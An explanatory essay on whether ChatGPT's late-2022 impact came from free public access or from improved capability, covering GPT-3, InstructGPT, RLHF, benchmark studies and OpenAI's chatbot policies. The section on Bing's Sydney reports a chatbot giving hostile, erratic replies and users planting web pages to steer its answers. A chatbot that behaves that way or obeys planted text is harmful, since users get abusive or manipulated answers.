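# Was the ChatGPT shock caused by free public access or by a jump in capability?

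## What was released on 30 November 2022, and what already existed?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released on the web on 30 November 2022. Anyone who opened an account could type a request in ordinary language and get a written answer for free. Within weeks, people around the world were arguing about what it meant for schools, jobs and search engines. Yet most of the technology already existed. Developers had been using OpenAI's language models for more than two years, and models closely related to ChatGPT's for much of 2022. The attention may have come when it did because the model had become much better, or because a large public could now try such a model easily and for free.

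A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. It produces sentences by repeating this prediction, and a large enough model can translate, summarise, answer questions or write computer code this way. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a text engine more than a finished assistant, because the user had to supply a pattern for it to continue. Someone who wanted a French translation might type a few English sentences with their French versions, add a new English sentence, and let the model continue.

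A model's latent capability is what it can do when a skilled person prompts it well, and its usable capability is what an ordinary person gets from it without special skill or effort. GPT-3's latent capability was far greater than its usable capability.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

| Date | Release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 through OpenAI's API | Approved applicants could send text to the model |
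| 18 November 2021 | End of the API waitlist | Any developer in a supported country could sign up |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT as the API's default | The models followed plain instructions better |
| 15 March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | A new version, which could also edit and insert text |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | Longer and clearer answers |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A free chat page for the public |
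| 1 February 2023 | ChatGPT Plus | A paid tier |
| 1 March 2023 | The ChatGPT model in the API | Developers could build on it |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A stronger model, which also accepted images |

The dates up to ChatGPT's launch come from OpenAI's posts, with one exception. The text-davinci-003 date comes from Eleti's *Update README for text-davinci-003* (2022), a change to the company's code repository. The 2023 dates come from Plushcap, an index of company blog posts.

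OpenAI's API (application programming interface) was a paid channel through which a developer's software could send text to a model and receive its output, or "text in, text out", as OpenAI (2020) put it. Developers had to pass a review before launching a product built on it, and reviewers looked especially closely at open-ended uses, in which end users can generate large amounts of whatever text they like. A general chatbot is among the most open-ended applications. Even so, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 by March 2021, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, and tens of thousands of developers were already on the platform when OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist that November. They also had the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts.

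The larger change in 2022 was in how models were trained. Instruction tuning trains an existing model further on instructions and good responses to them, so that it carries out a request where a raw model might just continue the text. OpenAI's method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes three steps for InstructGPT. First, people write good answers to customers' prompts, and the model is trained on them. People then rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

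Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured the InstructGPT models at about the same rate. All of them judged answers to prompts from people who already used the API, so the result is only indirect evidence of what the general public would prefer, and even less direct evidence of raw ability. OpenAI interpreted the tuning as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. On that interpretation, the tuning made the model much more usable while adding little to its underlying ability.

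OpenAI released its next model, text-davinci-002, with little publicity. A post about editing text introduced it as the latest version of GPT-3, at the same price as before. The name GPT-3.5 became public only later. It covers OpenAI's family of 2022 models, including text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the model behind the first ChatGPT.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT using the InstructGPT method, adapted for conversation. Trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. OpenAI (2022) says it started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. A chat interface lets a user ask a follow-up question or correct a misunderstanding without writing a new prompt from scratch. In an example chosen to suit its product, OpenAI asked both models about the time Christopher Columbus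 came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506 and then imagined the visit anyway.

Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on making models do what users want, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that developers had been able to use something equivalent for almost a year. The dates support this only roughly. InstructGPT became the default model on the API ten months before ChatGPT's release, but OpenAI had built it on GPT-3. The closest model to ChatGPT by base model was text-davinci-002, the first GPT-3.5 model for following instructions, which had been on the API since March, eight and a half months before ChatGPT. Its training differed from ChatGPT's, however. According to a comparison by the data company Scale, which VentureBeat quoted at the time, text-davinci-002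 learned from written demonstrations and highly rated samples, whereas text-davinci-003 used RLHF proper. That made text-davinci-003 the closest to ChatGPT by training method, but developers had had access to it for only two days.

When ChatGPT launched, text-davinci-003 had been out for only two days, too short a time to learn much from how users received it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Leike said the model did better with raters "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

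### A low-key research preview

OpenAI began building the chatbot in early 2022, partly because conversation would supply constant feedback for training, according to Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT*. Altman (2025), the company's chief executive, recalls in *Reflections* that the staff had also noticed how much developers enjoyed talking to the model in the Playground, and planned a demo around that called "Chat With GPT-3.5".

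OpenAI nearly abandoned the project. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that early testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI turned for a while to expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Brockman telling Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." OpenAI shelved the general chatbot in the autumn and brought it back in November.

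John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the ChatGPT team, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out. The staff were cool about ChatGPT partly because they already had this much stronger model to compare it with. Their reaction is therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT would strike outsiders, who couldn't make that comparison.

Before ChatGPT's launch, according to Schulman, 30 or 40 friends and family members had free use of a chat model from the same project. They liked it, but nobody raved, so neither capability nor free access alone easily explains the later public reaction. Schulman suggested that users of the public version taught one another what to do with it, which a few dozen testers could hardly have done on the same scale.

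The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the launch consisted of one blog post and a single tweet from Altman. OpenAI called the release a "research preview", and the post listed faults including plausible but wrong answers, sensitivity to small changes of wording, and overlong responses. These choices are part of framing, meaning how a company presents a release and how others interpret it, for example as a research demo, a product or a danger. The post also described ChatGPT as part of OpenAI's "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adapt gradually.

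A year after the launch, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, had not noticed ChatGPT's release. In the same passage, which Willison quotes, they wrote that staff who knew of the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Their account of the betting pool relied on one employee, though the full article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. The guess looks cautious even compared with the use of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) had announced four weeks earlier that more than 3 million people were using it, though that total had built up over months rather than a single week.

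Brockman said on Twitter that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its release. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

The figure of 100 million users soon overtook the first-week million in public discussion, often without its source. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after launch. Analysts at the bank UBS made the estimate, in part from Similarweb's web traffic data, which showed an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. OpenAI had not released a count. Altman's later essay implies about 100 million *weekly* users towards the end of 2023, which is consistent with the UBS figure but doesn't confirm it. Growth was extraordinary on any of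 these numbers, but the 100 million is an outside estimate based partly on web traffic and should be given a wider margin of error than the first-week million.

Developers got API access to the model behind ChatGPT only in March 2023, three months after the public could use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. With GPT-3, developers had access first, and most people never got to use it.

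### Two versions of the argument

Salience is how much attention the public, the press or decision-makers give an issue at a particular time. A salience shock is a sudden, large rise in that attention. The term does not specify the cause, which can be a change in the thing itself or people noticing something that already existed.

Attention also differs from institutional action, meaning what governments, companies, schools and other organisations do. Writing eight weeks after the launch, Kahn reported both. People were suddenly talking about what AI might do to their jobs, companies and schools. As for action, Google had reportedly declared an internal "code red", and Microsoft had agreed to put as much as $10 billion into OpenAI. Not all of this action can be credited to ChatGPT. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment three years before and had since added $2 billion without disclosing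 it, and OpenAI was already raising money from other investors when the chatbot appeared.

The argument that access caused the shock has a strong and a weak version. Access means everything that decides whether a person can use a released model, including price, sign-up, interface, permitted uses and the skill required. The strong version holds that capability hardly mattered, and that if OpenAI had put text-davinci-002 behind a free chat page in the spring of 2022, much the same uproar would have followed half a year sooner. Statements from people who built ChatGPT support this version. Schulman told Heaven that the models' raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, and that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Leike also denied that it was fundamentally more capable than what came before.

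In the weak version, capability was necessary, but once the models were good enough to hold a stranger's interest, access determined when the shock came and how large it was. A free model that often produced nonsense would have amused people for only a few days. The accounts of ChatGPT's developers also support this version. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, then added that it was also maybe "slightly above threshold" in how seldom it made things up. Liam Fedus, another developer, told Heaven that the conversational training data had made a big difference.

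The answer depends heavily on whether RLHF counts as access or capability. This training lets a novice get a good answer with less skill, so it counts towards access under the definition above. It also changes what the model writes, which most people would call an improvement in capability. An access explanation that includes RLHF is easy to defend, but it includes much of what the other side argues. The more demanding claim is that, with the same model, changing only the page, the price and the sign-up would have caused the shock. OpenAI never tested this in public, because it released the new model and the free page on the same day.

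## How much more capable was ChatGPT than earlier models?

Most people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks had never used a recent language model, so their amazement is weak evidence that the technology had just improved sharply. A better test is to give ChatGPT and its predecessors the same requests. Researchers have compared OpenAI's models using benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with known answers) and human raters, who judge two models' responses to the same request. The two methods give quite different impressions of how much the models improved.

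### Scores on standard language tasks

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University, 2023) compares six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. The oldest model was davinci, the original GPT-3, and the newest was gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model released to developers in March 2023. The other four were text-davinci-001 (an InstructGPT model built on GPT-3), code-davinci-002 (the base model of the GPT-3.5 family), text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

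The tasks included judging whether a review is favourable, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In "zero-shot" tests the prompt stated only the task, while in "few-shot" tests it began with one or three solved examples. A prompt's wording can change a model's score a good deal, so the researchers chose the three prompts that worked best for each dataset.

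The table gives some of the zero-shot scores, rounded and out of 100. Most are percentages of correct answers, but reading comprehension and relation extraction are scored with F1, which penalises both missing and extra material.

| Task and dataset | davinci (GPT-3) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews (SemEval) | 10 | 91 | 89 | 91 |
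| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 78 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1) | 69 | 89 | 78 | 66 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, matched) | 30 | 46 | 64 | 68 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 32 | 70 | 81 | 77 |
| Relations between people and organisations (Tacred) | 2 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| What does the pronoun refer to? (WSC273) | 50 | 60 | 61 | 67 |
| Parts of speech (WSJ) | 0 | 70 | 88 | too few usable answers |

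Ye and colleagues concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 had comparable capabilities. The chat model did worse at reading comprehension, part-of-speech tagging and relation extraction, perhaps because OpenAI had used a smaller model. That would also fit its price, which was a tenth of text-davinci-003's. In the zero-shot results, it scored higher than text-davinci-003 on 7 of the 21 datasets and higher than the older text-davinci-002 on 12. It led text-davinci-002 by 22 to 27 points on all three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another.

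Some of the chat model's low scores result from the scoring method. On SQuAD, an automatic scorer compares each answer with a short reference phrase. Gpt-3.5-turbo tended to reply in complete sentences, which lost marks for their extra words even when they contained the right answer. In the study's more detailed results, which average over the three prompts, its F1 score rose from about 55 to 80 when the prompt included one example of a short answer. Text-davinci-003 reached 88 under the same conditions, so the scoring method explains much of the chat model's deficit but not all of it.

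The researchers also altered the test items and found that newer models handled the changes little better than older ones. When they changed the numbers in the sentence pairs of one inference dataset, accuracy fell from 70% to 22% for the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and from 68% to 52% for text-davinci-003. If the chat model had understood language much better in general, its accuracy should have fallen less.

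These results have some large limitations. The Fudan group tested the March 2023 model, and the version released in November 2022 may have been better or worse. Sample sizes also varied because OpenAI limited how quickly the researchers could send requests. Davinci and code-davinci-002 answered only 100 questions from each dataset, so a score near 50 has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 answered up to 1,000. Only text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo answered every question, so the comparison between them is the most reliable in the study.

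More important, the tests involved almost no conversation. They mostly required a label or a short phrase, which is a small part of what people want from a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that classification and question answering made up about 18% of the prompts OpenAI's customers typed into the Playground, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model could therefore become far better at drafting a letter without scoring higher on any of the 21 datasets.

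### What three examples could bring out

The Fudan results also give a rough measure of how far GPT-3's usable capability fell short of its latent capability. GPT-3 scored 10 on restaurant reviews when the prompt only described the task, and 99 when the prompt included three solved examples. The model could evidently tell a good review from a bad one, but without examples, only 13% of its replies were answers that the researchers could interpret.

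Smaller details of the prompt mattered too. The zero-shot prompts for GPT-3 ended with "Answer:". When Ye and colleagues removed it, the share of interpretable replies fell from 86% to zero on SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 100% to zero on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. GPT-3 therefore seemed unable to follow the question to newcomers who didn't know to end a prompt this way, even though developers who did could use it as a classifier.

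Examples also erased most of the difference among the GPT-3.5 models on SNLI. Averaged over three prompts, text-davinci-002 scored 47 without examples, text-davinci-003 scored 67 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 63. With three examples, the scores were 72, 72 and 68. The older model was nearly as able as its successors, but it needed examples to perform as well. On one of the two MNLI datasets, however, text-davinci-002 still trailed gpt-3.5-turbo by 11 points after three examples, though its scores there varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

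Examples in the prompt did not fix every weakness in GPT-3. Even with three examples, it scored 35 on SNLI, about what random guessing among the three possible labels would give, so it had little latent capability for that task.

### The preference experiment

Human ratings showed much larger differences than the benchmarks did. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors judge responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. In 85% of comparisons (±3 points), the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters.

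Better prompting closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode, and the team used the best one. With that text added, InstructGPT's share of wins against GPT-3 fell to 71%, which still left a considerable gap. An introduction written for each request might have closed more of it, but few ordinary users would have the patience to write one each time.

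The same training slightly lowered the model's scores on four academic benchmarks: two tests of reading comprehension, one of choosing plausible endings and one of translation from French. OpenAI's researchers call this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training repaired most of it, and on one of the tests InstructGPT ended up ahead of GPT-3. Judged by these scores alone, the model had barely changed, yet raters chose it five times out of six.

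The raters' preference reflected real differences between the models, at least in part. When customers asked for summaries or other outputs that should use only information from a supplied text, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits better, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. To illustrate the difference, the researchers picked an example in which a user asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. According to Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting.

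OpenAI also trained copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these copies in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively. Training on benchmark-like tasks evidently helped users much less than training on requests like their own, which is a good reason not to treat the flat scores from Fudan as a measure of how much better ChatGPT was to use.

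The experiment is limited evidence about ChatGPT because it compares InstructGPT with GPT-3, and developers had moved well beyond GPT-3 by November 2022. OpenAI also noted that the InstructGPT models it sold through its API used the same human feedback as those in the experiment but a slightly different training method. Ye and colleagues identify it as the supervised method that OpenAI also used for text-davinci-002. Preferences also measure ability only indirectly, since a rater may like an answer for its tone.

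### Did human feedback make the difference?

OpenAI could have tuned ChatGPT with supervised training alone, in which a model only imitates good answers, but it also used RLHF. In January 2023, two experts in the field disagreed publicly about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success.

One was Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Schulman told Manke that the first version of RLHF resembling the present one came from a paper whose first author was Christiano. The other was Oliver Habryka, who feared that research on RLHF had hastened a commercial race in AI. Neither was neutral. Christiano was defending the decision to work on RLHF, which was easier to do if its commercial effect was modest. Habryka's complaint depended mainly on that effect being large.

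Christiano thought RLHF itself had a real but modest effect, based on comparisons between text-davinci-002, which had only supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its end users and had made it easy for many people to access, at a time when the public hadn't kept up with progress since GPT-3. He believed supervised training on good dialogues would have produced nearly the same reaction.

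Habryka replied that RLHF deserved most of the credit because it was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also considered it more practical than training on example dialogues, which are laborious to write well and give a developer less control over details such as whether a chatbot makes offensive remarks. He saw such remarks as the main problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

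The benchmark evidence is against Habryka on the first of these points. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have different base models, and the difference in performance was large. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 35 on SNLI and text-davinci-001, its tuned version, scored 45. Code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model before any instruction tuning, scored 75. Two of those scores are based on only 100 questions, but a 40-point gap is too wide to be sampling error. RLHF cannot have produced the gap, because code-davinci-002 was not trained with it.

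The evidence comparing RLHF with supervised training alone is more mixed. In the InstructGPT experiment, raters preferred the full RLHF model to a supervised-only version of the same size in about 73% of comparisons, which is more than a modest margin. But the supervised version had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and the method behind text-davinci-002 was stronger than plain imitation because it added the model's own best outputs to the human examples. A supervised model trained on plenty of good dialogue might have come closer to the RLHF model.

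Ye and colleagues agreed with Christiano about task performance. They found text-davinci-003 no better than text-davinci-002 on most tasks and concluded that RLHF mainly makes responses more human-like. But their summary understates text-davinci-003's 20-point lead on SNLI when the prompt contained no examples. With three examples, the lead vanished. If RLHF caused that lead, it gave ordinary users performance that had previously required careful prompting.

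#### The case of Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Users knew it by its internal name, Sydney, and it soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka saw Sydney as a natural experiment in how much RLHF mattered to a chatbot's commercial viability. Relying on an outsider's reconstruction of how Microsoft had built it, he inferred that Sydney had received the next best training after RLHF, and that the result was a product no company could profitably sell, whereas RLHF produced a viable one.

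Another participant in the discussion explained why the benchmark comparisons might not have shown this. Tests like the ones from Fudan average over ordinary questions that aren't written to make the model misbehave, as some users of a public chatbot try to do. Two models with nearly the same average accuracy can act very differently under such pressure, and a few appalling replies may matter more to a large company than thousands of adequate ones. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted pages for it to find to steer its answers, which the benchmarks didn't test.

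Sydney is still poor evidence about RLHF in particular, because nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it. It also repeated itself a lot, which one participant had not seen in text-davinci-002 or an early-2022 version of Google's LaMDA, even though neither had gone through RLHF. The repetition therefore suggests careless supervised training more than a limit of supervised training itself.

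RLHF also doesn't automatically prevent misuse, because its effect on a chatbot's behavior depends on what the raters reward. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. The team had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, and left teaching the model to refuse harmful requests for later work.

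Christiano and Habryka may both have been largely right, about different things. Someone else in the discussion guessed that the two training methods differ modestly in how often they produce good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones. Developers who pay for an API can filter outputs themselves, but a company that opens a chat page to everyone has to rely more on the model, so resistance to abuse may be a condition for public access. If so, the effects of RLHF and the free page are hard to separate, because OpenAI might not have risked offering the page without RLHF.

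#### Reports from experienced users

A few people in the same discussion had used OpenAI's models before ChatGPT came out. Their impressions are useful because the chat page was less of a change for them than for the public. One had run informal Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found the dialogue unimpressive, but within a day of ChatGPT's release thought it was clearly better. Another had spent the previous month experimenting with GPT-3 and found the two interfaces about equally convenient. For this person, the major change was that ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for longer. A third thought the excitement came from a free and convenient chat window, and expected that journalists and investors would have been just as impressed by a model tuned with cruder methods.

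These are anecdotes, and the first person admitted that poor prompting could explain the result. Still, two of the three noticed an improvement in conversation, which neither the Fudan tests nor the InstructGPT experiment was well suited to measuring. Only about 8% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data were chat.

### The threshold view

A small improvement can have a large effect if it makes a model good enough that people find it worth using. Schulman's remark about a threshold for invented facts is some evidence for this. He also told Manke that ChatGPT had "a little more self-awareness", apparently about its own limits. From inside OpenAI, he had watched the models improve gradually, with no sudden change.

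Gradual progress could produce a threshold. Suppose that a new user gives up on a chatbot at the first invented answer, and that errors occur independently. At GPT-3's rate of invention in the InstructGPT experiment, 41%, the chance of getting five sound answers in a row is about 7%. At InstructGPT's rate of 21%, it is about 31%. Roughly halving the error rate therefore makes the user more than four times as likely to get through five questions without an invented answer. Real users are more forgiving and their questions vary, but reducing errors has a similar compounding effect on any task that needs several good answers in a row.

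The same figures are a problem for the threshold view. InstructGPT had achieved this improvement by January 2022, when it became the default model on the API, but there was no great public excitement. Either the threshold was higher, or crossing it had little effect until ordinary people could try the model. Schulman gave no error rate for ChatGPT, so we can't say how much it improved on InstructGPT.

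Altman has been no more precise. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), recorded at a conference held by the payments company Stripe, he wondered why GPT-3.5, rather than the model before or after it, took most people from "not that impressive" to "going to change the world". "I really can't explain it," he said. He was equally unsure why AI coding tools suddenly took off about three years later, though he listed stronger reasoning, more data and feedback from users among the likely causes.

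In the same conversation, he described a more recent case, a personal AI agent called OpenClaw. It had let him automate his home in a way that he thought should already have been possible with earlier systems. He explained that the models had crossed a threshold and that the designer had also got a few important ideas right. If ChatGPT was similar, its success depended on both capability and design and can't be credited to just one of them.

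The weakness of the threshold view is that people have so far identified the threshold only in hindsight, by looking at which models succeeded. If text-davinci-002 had become popular in the spring of 2022, they could have said that it crossed the threshold. The view would be better supported if someone had named a level of reliability in advance and then shown that public interest rose when a model reached it. It explains how the public reaction could be enormous even though benchmark scores were flat, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT's reliability was the deciding factor.

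### Which kinds of jump remain possible

Of the possible explanations, a sudden, general rise in latent capability in November 2022 has the least support. The March 2023 chat model did about as well as text-davinci-003 across a wide range of tasks, and text-davinci-002 came close to both on some of the hardest tasks when the prompt included examples. The explanation would hold only if the launch version was much stronger than the model OpenAI sold three months later, which would contradict what Schulman and Leike have said about the launch version.

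A large rise in latent capability came before ChatGPT, with the GPT-3.5 base model, and developers had an instruction-following version of that model by March 2022. Members of the public who had last heard about language models when GPT-3 appeared, or who had only used the scripted chatbots on company websites, saw this progress all at once in November. They were right that AI had become much more capable, though anyone who assumed the improvement had just happened was mistaken.

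ChatGPT may still have been a jump in usable capability. The preference experiment shows that tuning can transform what people get from a model while barely changing its benchmark scores, and text-davinci-003's lead when tested without examples also suggests this. No one has published a comparison of text-davinci-002 and the launch version of ChatGPT in long conversations with ordinary people, which would settle how large the jump was. Until then, the claim that the older model would have caused the same uproar if it had been free to use online is plausible given its knowledge and reasoning, but much more doubtful given its conversational ability.

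## What did a free chat page change?

The older model was technically already free to try online. Anyone who signed up for OpenAI's API could use text-davinci-002 in the Playground, and *How to use the GPT-3 language model* (Willison, 2022) showed readers how to do it without writing code. Willison wrote the guide that June after asking his Twitter followers whether they had tried GPT-3. The most common answer by a wide margin was that they didn't know how.

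ChatGPT therefore didn't open a door that had been locked. It changed several smaller things on the same day, and some of them probably mattered much more than others. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, offer a way to separate them. Release, in their terms, is whether a developer makes a system or its components available. Access is what people need in order to use the available components, and it has three parts:

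- resourcing, which is mostly computing infrastructure and money;
- technical usability, which covers interfaces, APIs, eligibility rules, licences and the skill a user needs;
- utility, which is whether people can benefit from features such as the languages a model handles or the length of text it accepts.

Once a model is easy to access, it can reach many people, a further stage that Solaiman and colleagues call scale. They wrote with hindsight, and partly to compare models that anyone can download with models that stay on a company's servers. Their framework doesn't measure how much any one barrier matters, but it explains how a company can release a model that hardly anyone outside the field uses.

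The framework also doesn't count a model's performance on tasks as part of access, so most of the effect of RLHF falls outside it. Utility, as the framework defines it, seems to have changed little in November 2022, since ChatGPT took in and returned text, as its predecessors did. Usability changed the most, and resourcing changed too.

### Price and sign-up

A new API account came with $18 of credit, which expired after three months. Willison put the cost of a request at less than ten cents, so the credit covered more than 180 requests. Someone who wanted to spend an evening finding out what a language model could do could therefore do so for free in June 2022, as they could with ChatGPT in December.

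In the Playground, every click on the Submit button used up credit, and a person who kept going would eventually have to pay. On ChatGPT's free page, people could ask twenty idle questions without thinking about the cost. This probably encouraged repeated use more than it encouraged first tries.

Research on free offers suggests that even a tiny price can put people off. According to J-PAL, an anti-poverty research centre, 99% of pregnant women at clinics in Kenya took an insecticide-treated bednet when it was free, and 39% did when it cost 60 cents. But 60 cents may be a real obstacle for a poor family, and the comparison is between free and paid, whereas GPT-3 and ChatGPT were both free to begin with.

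Kellogg Insight's *How Offering a Product for Free Can Backfire* describes experiments in which a zero price made people look harder at the time, effort or risk a product involved. When these were high, demand was lower at a price of zero than at a very small price. GPT-3's free credit resembles such an offer, because it cost no money but came with an unfamiliar page and no obvious purpose. ChatGPT was free and took little effort to use. If the parallel holds, being free helped ChatGPT much more than it would have helped a page as awkward as the Playground. The experiments weren't about chatbots, so this is only a plausible guess.

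Sign-up changed less than one might expect. An API account required an email address, a phone that could receive a text message, and residence in a supported country, and ChatGPT's users also had to open an account. The larger obstacle was that the API seemed to be meant for other people. When OpenAI dropped the waitlist in 2021, it announced that *developers* could now sign up. According to a user's walkthrough on Towards AI, OpenAI also asked what the account was for, such as building a product, study or journalism. Willison thought many people stayed away because OpenAI marketed GPT-3 as "the OpenAI API", which sounded like a lot of work. Heaven notes that OpenAI had pitched none of the earlier versions to the public.

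Some programmers were slow to see how much free public access mattered. Computer Things' *GPT is revolutionary* (2023), an essay from a programming newsletter, describes how its writer argued with other programmers about what ChatGPT would do to software engineering and missed that the general public could use it for free. A friend who "couldn't call an API to save his life" was using it without difficulty, and had concluded from its answers that it was sentient. The friend wouldn't have needed to call an API in June 2022 either, because he could have used the Playground. But he would have needed to know that it existed and that he was welcome there, which is as much a matter of framing as of access.

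### Interface, prompting and sharing

The Playground had a large text box, a green Submit button and a panel of sliders. Willison left the sliders alone for 99% of his requests, but a newcomer couldn't know that they hardly mattered. In *First steps with GPT-3 for frontend developers*, Heckel describes getting into the Playground during the API's beta period and not knowing where to start, or even what to do with GPT-3. A page that confused a web developer was unlikely to win over the public.

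The two pages also organised the text differently. In the Playground, the model's output appeared in the same box as the prompt, highlighted in green, and the user could type more underneath and resubmit the whole document. Willison liked to follow a story with "Now add a twist". Users could therefore make follow-up requests before ChatGPT, but they had to discover this for themselves, and each request cost credit. On a chat page, it is obvious that you can reply. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT more readily inferred what users meant, and that they could get what they wanted "by going back and forth".

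Prompting had been getting easier for some time. In 2020, Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* promised to teach readers how to "program GPT-3 to chat with you". By June 2022, the sample text in the Playground's empty box was a plain instruction to write a tagline for an ice cream shop. Instruction tuning had made such requests work months before the chat page existed. Willison still compared prompting to casting spells, but simple tasks already took much less skill, and the most room for improvement was in conversation.

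Sharing is the most easily overlooked part of access. Schulman recalled that his Twitter feed filled with ChatGPT screenshots in the days after the launch. People had also been showing off GPT-3 on Twitter since 2020, and Heckel became curious partly because of those posts. But someone impressed by a GPT-3 screenshot in 2020 had to join a waitlist, while someone impressed by a ChatGPT screenshot in December 2022 could try the same request, or a harder one, within minutes. A chat is also easy to read in a screenshot because the question and answer are laid out separately.

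### Why did nobody else build it?

Altman's first public explanation did not mention OpenAI's own rules. Asked in January 2023 why ChatGPT had surprised people so much, he first said he didn't know. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he then said the model had been in the API for about ten months, a figure that fits InstructGPT better than text-davinci-002. He had expected someone else to build a good user experience around it. OpenAI believed people wanted to use these models through dialogue and kept urging developers to build such a product, but they "wouldn't quite do it". He thought the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT should have been predictable, and he wanted to work out why he had misjudged the reaction.

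A reader of the transcript objected that OpenAI had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Two threads on OpenAI's developer forum largely support the objection. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, someone asked whether the API could power an open-ended conversational AI. The reply was no, because the risks were "too high" that people would become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or turn to it for medical or legal advice. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that changes to the guidelines had ruled out an application halfway through its development. The reply listed dangers such as false medical information and incitement to violence, and explained that the guidelines limited chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose". Neither thread is dated, so we can't tell from them how long the rules stayed in that form.

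A developer could get a narrower product approved more easily. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a programming book, shows readers how to build an application that answers questions only from a file the developer supplies. OpenAI's guidelines classed such an application as "almost-always approvable" because, unlike a general chatbot, it had a limited scope and didn't produce open-ended responses.

At least one person, the game designer Jason Rohrer, built something open-ended anyway. He used GPT-3 to make a warm and curious chatbot called Samantha, and let other people create their own versions. One man made a close imitation of his dead fiancée. NDTV reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project or shut it down, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add the tool, and OpenAI ended his access. Other developers who heard about this had a good reason not to build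 similar chatbots.

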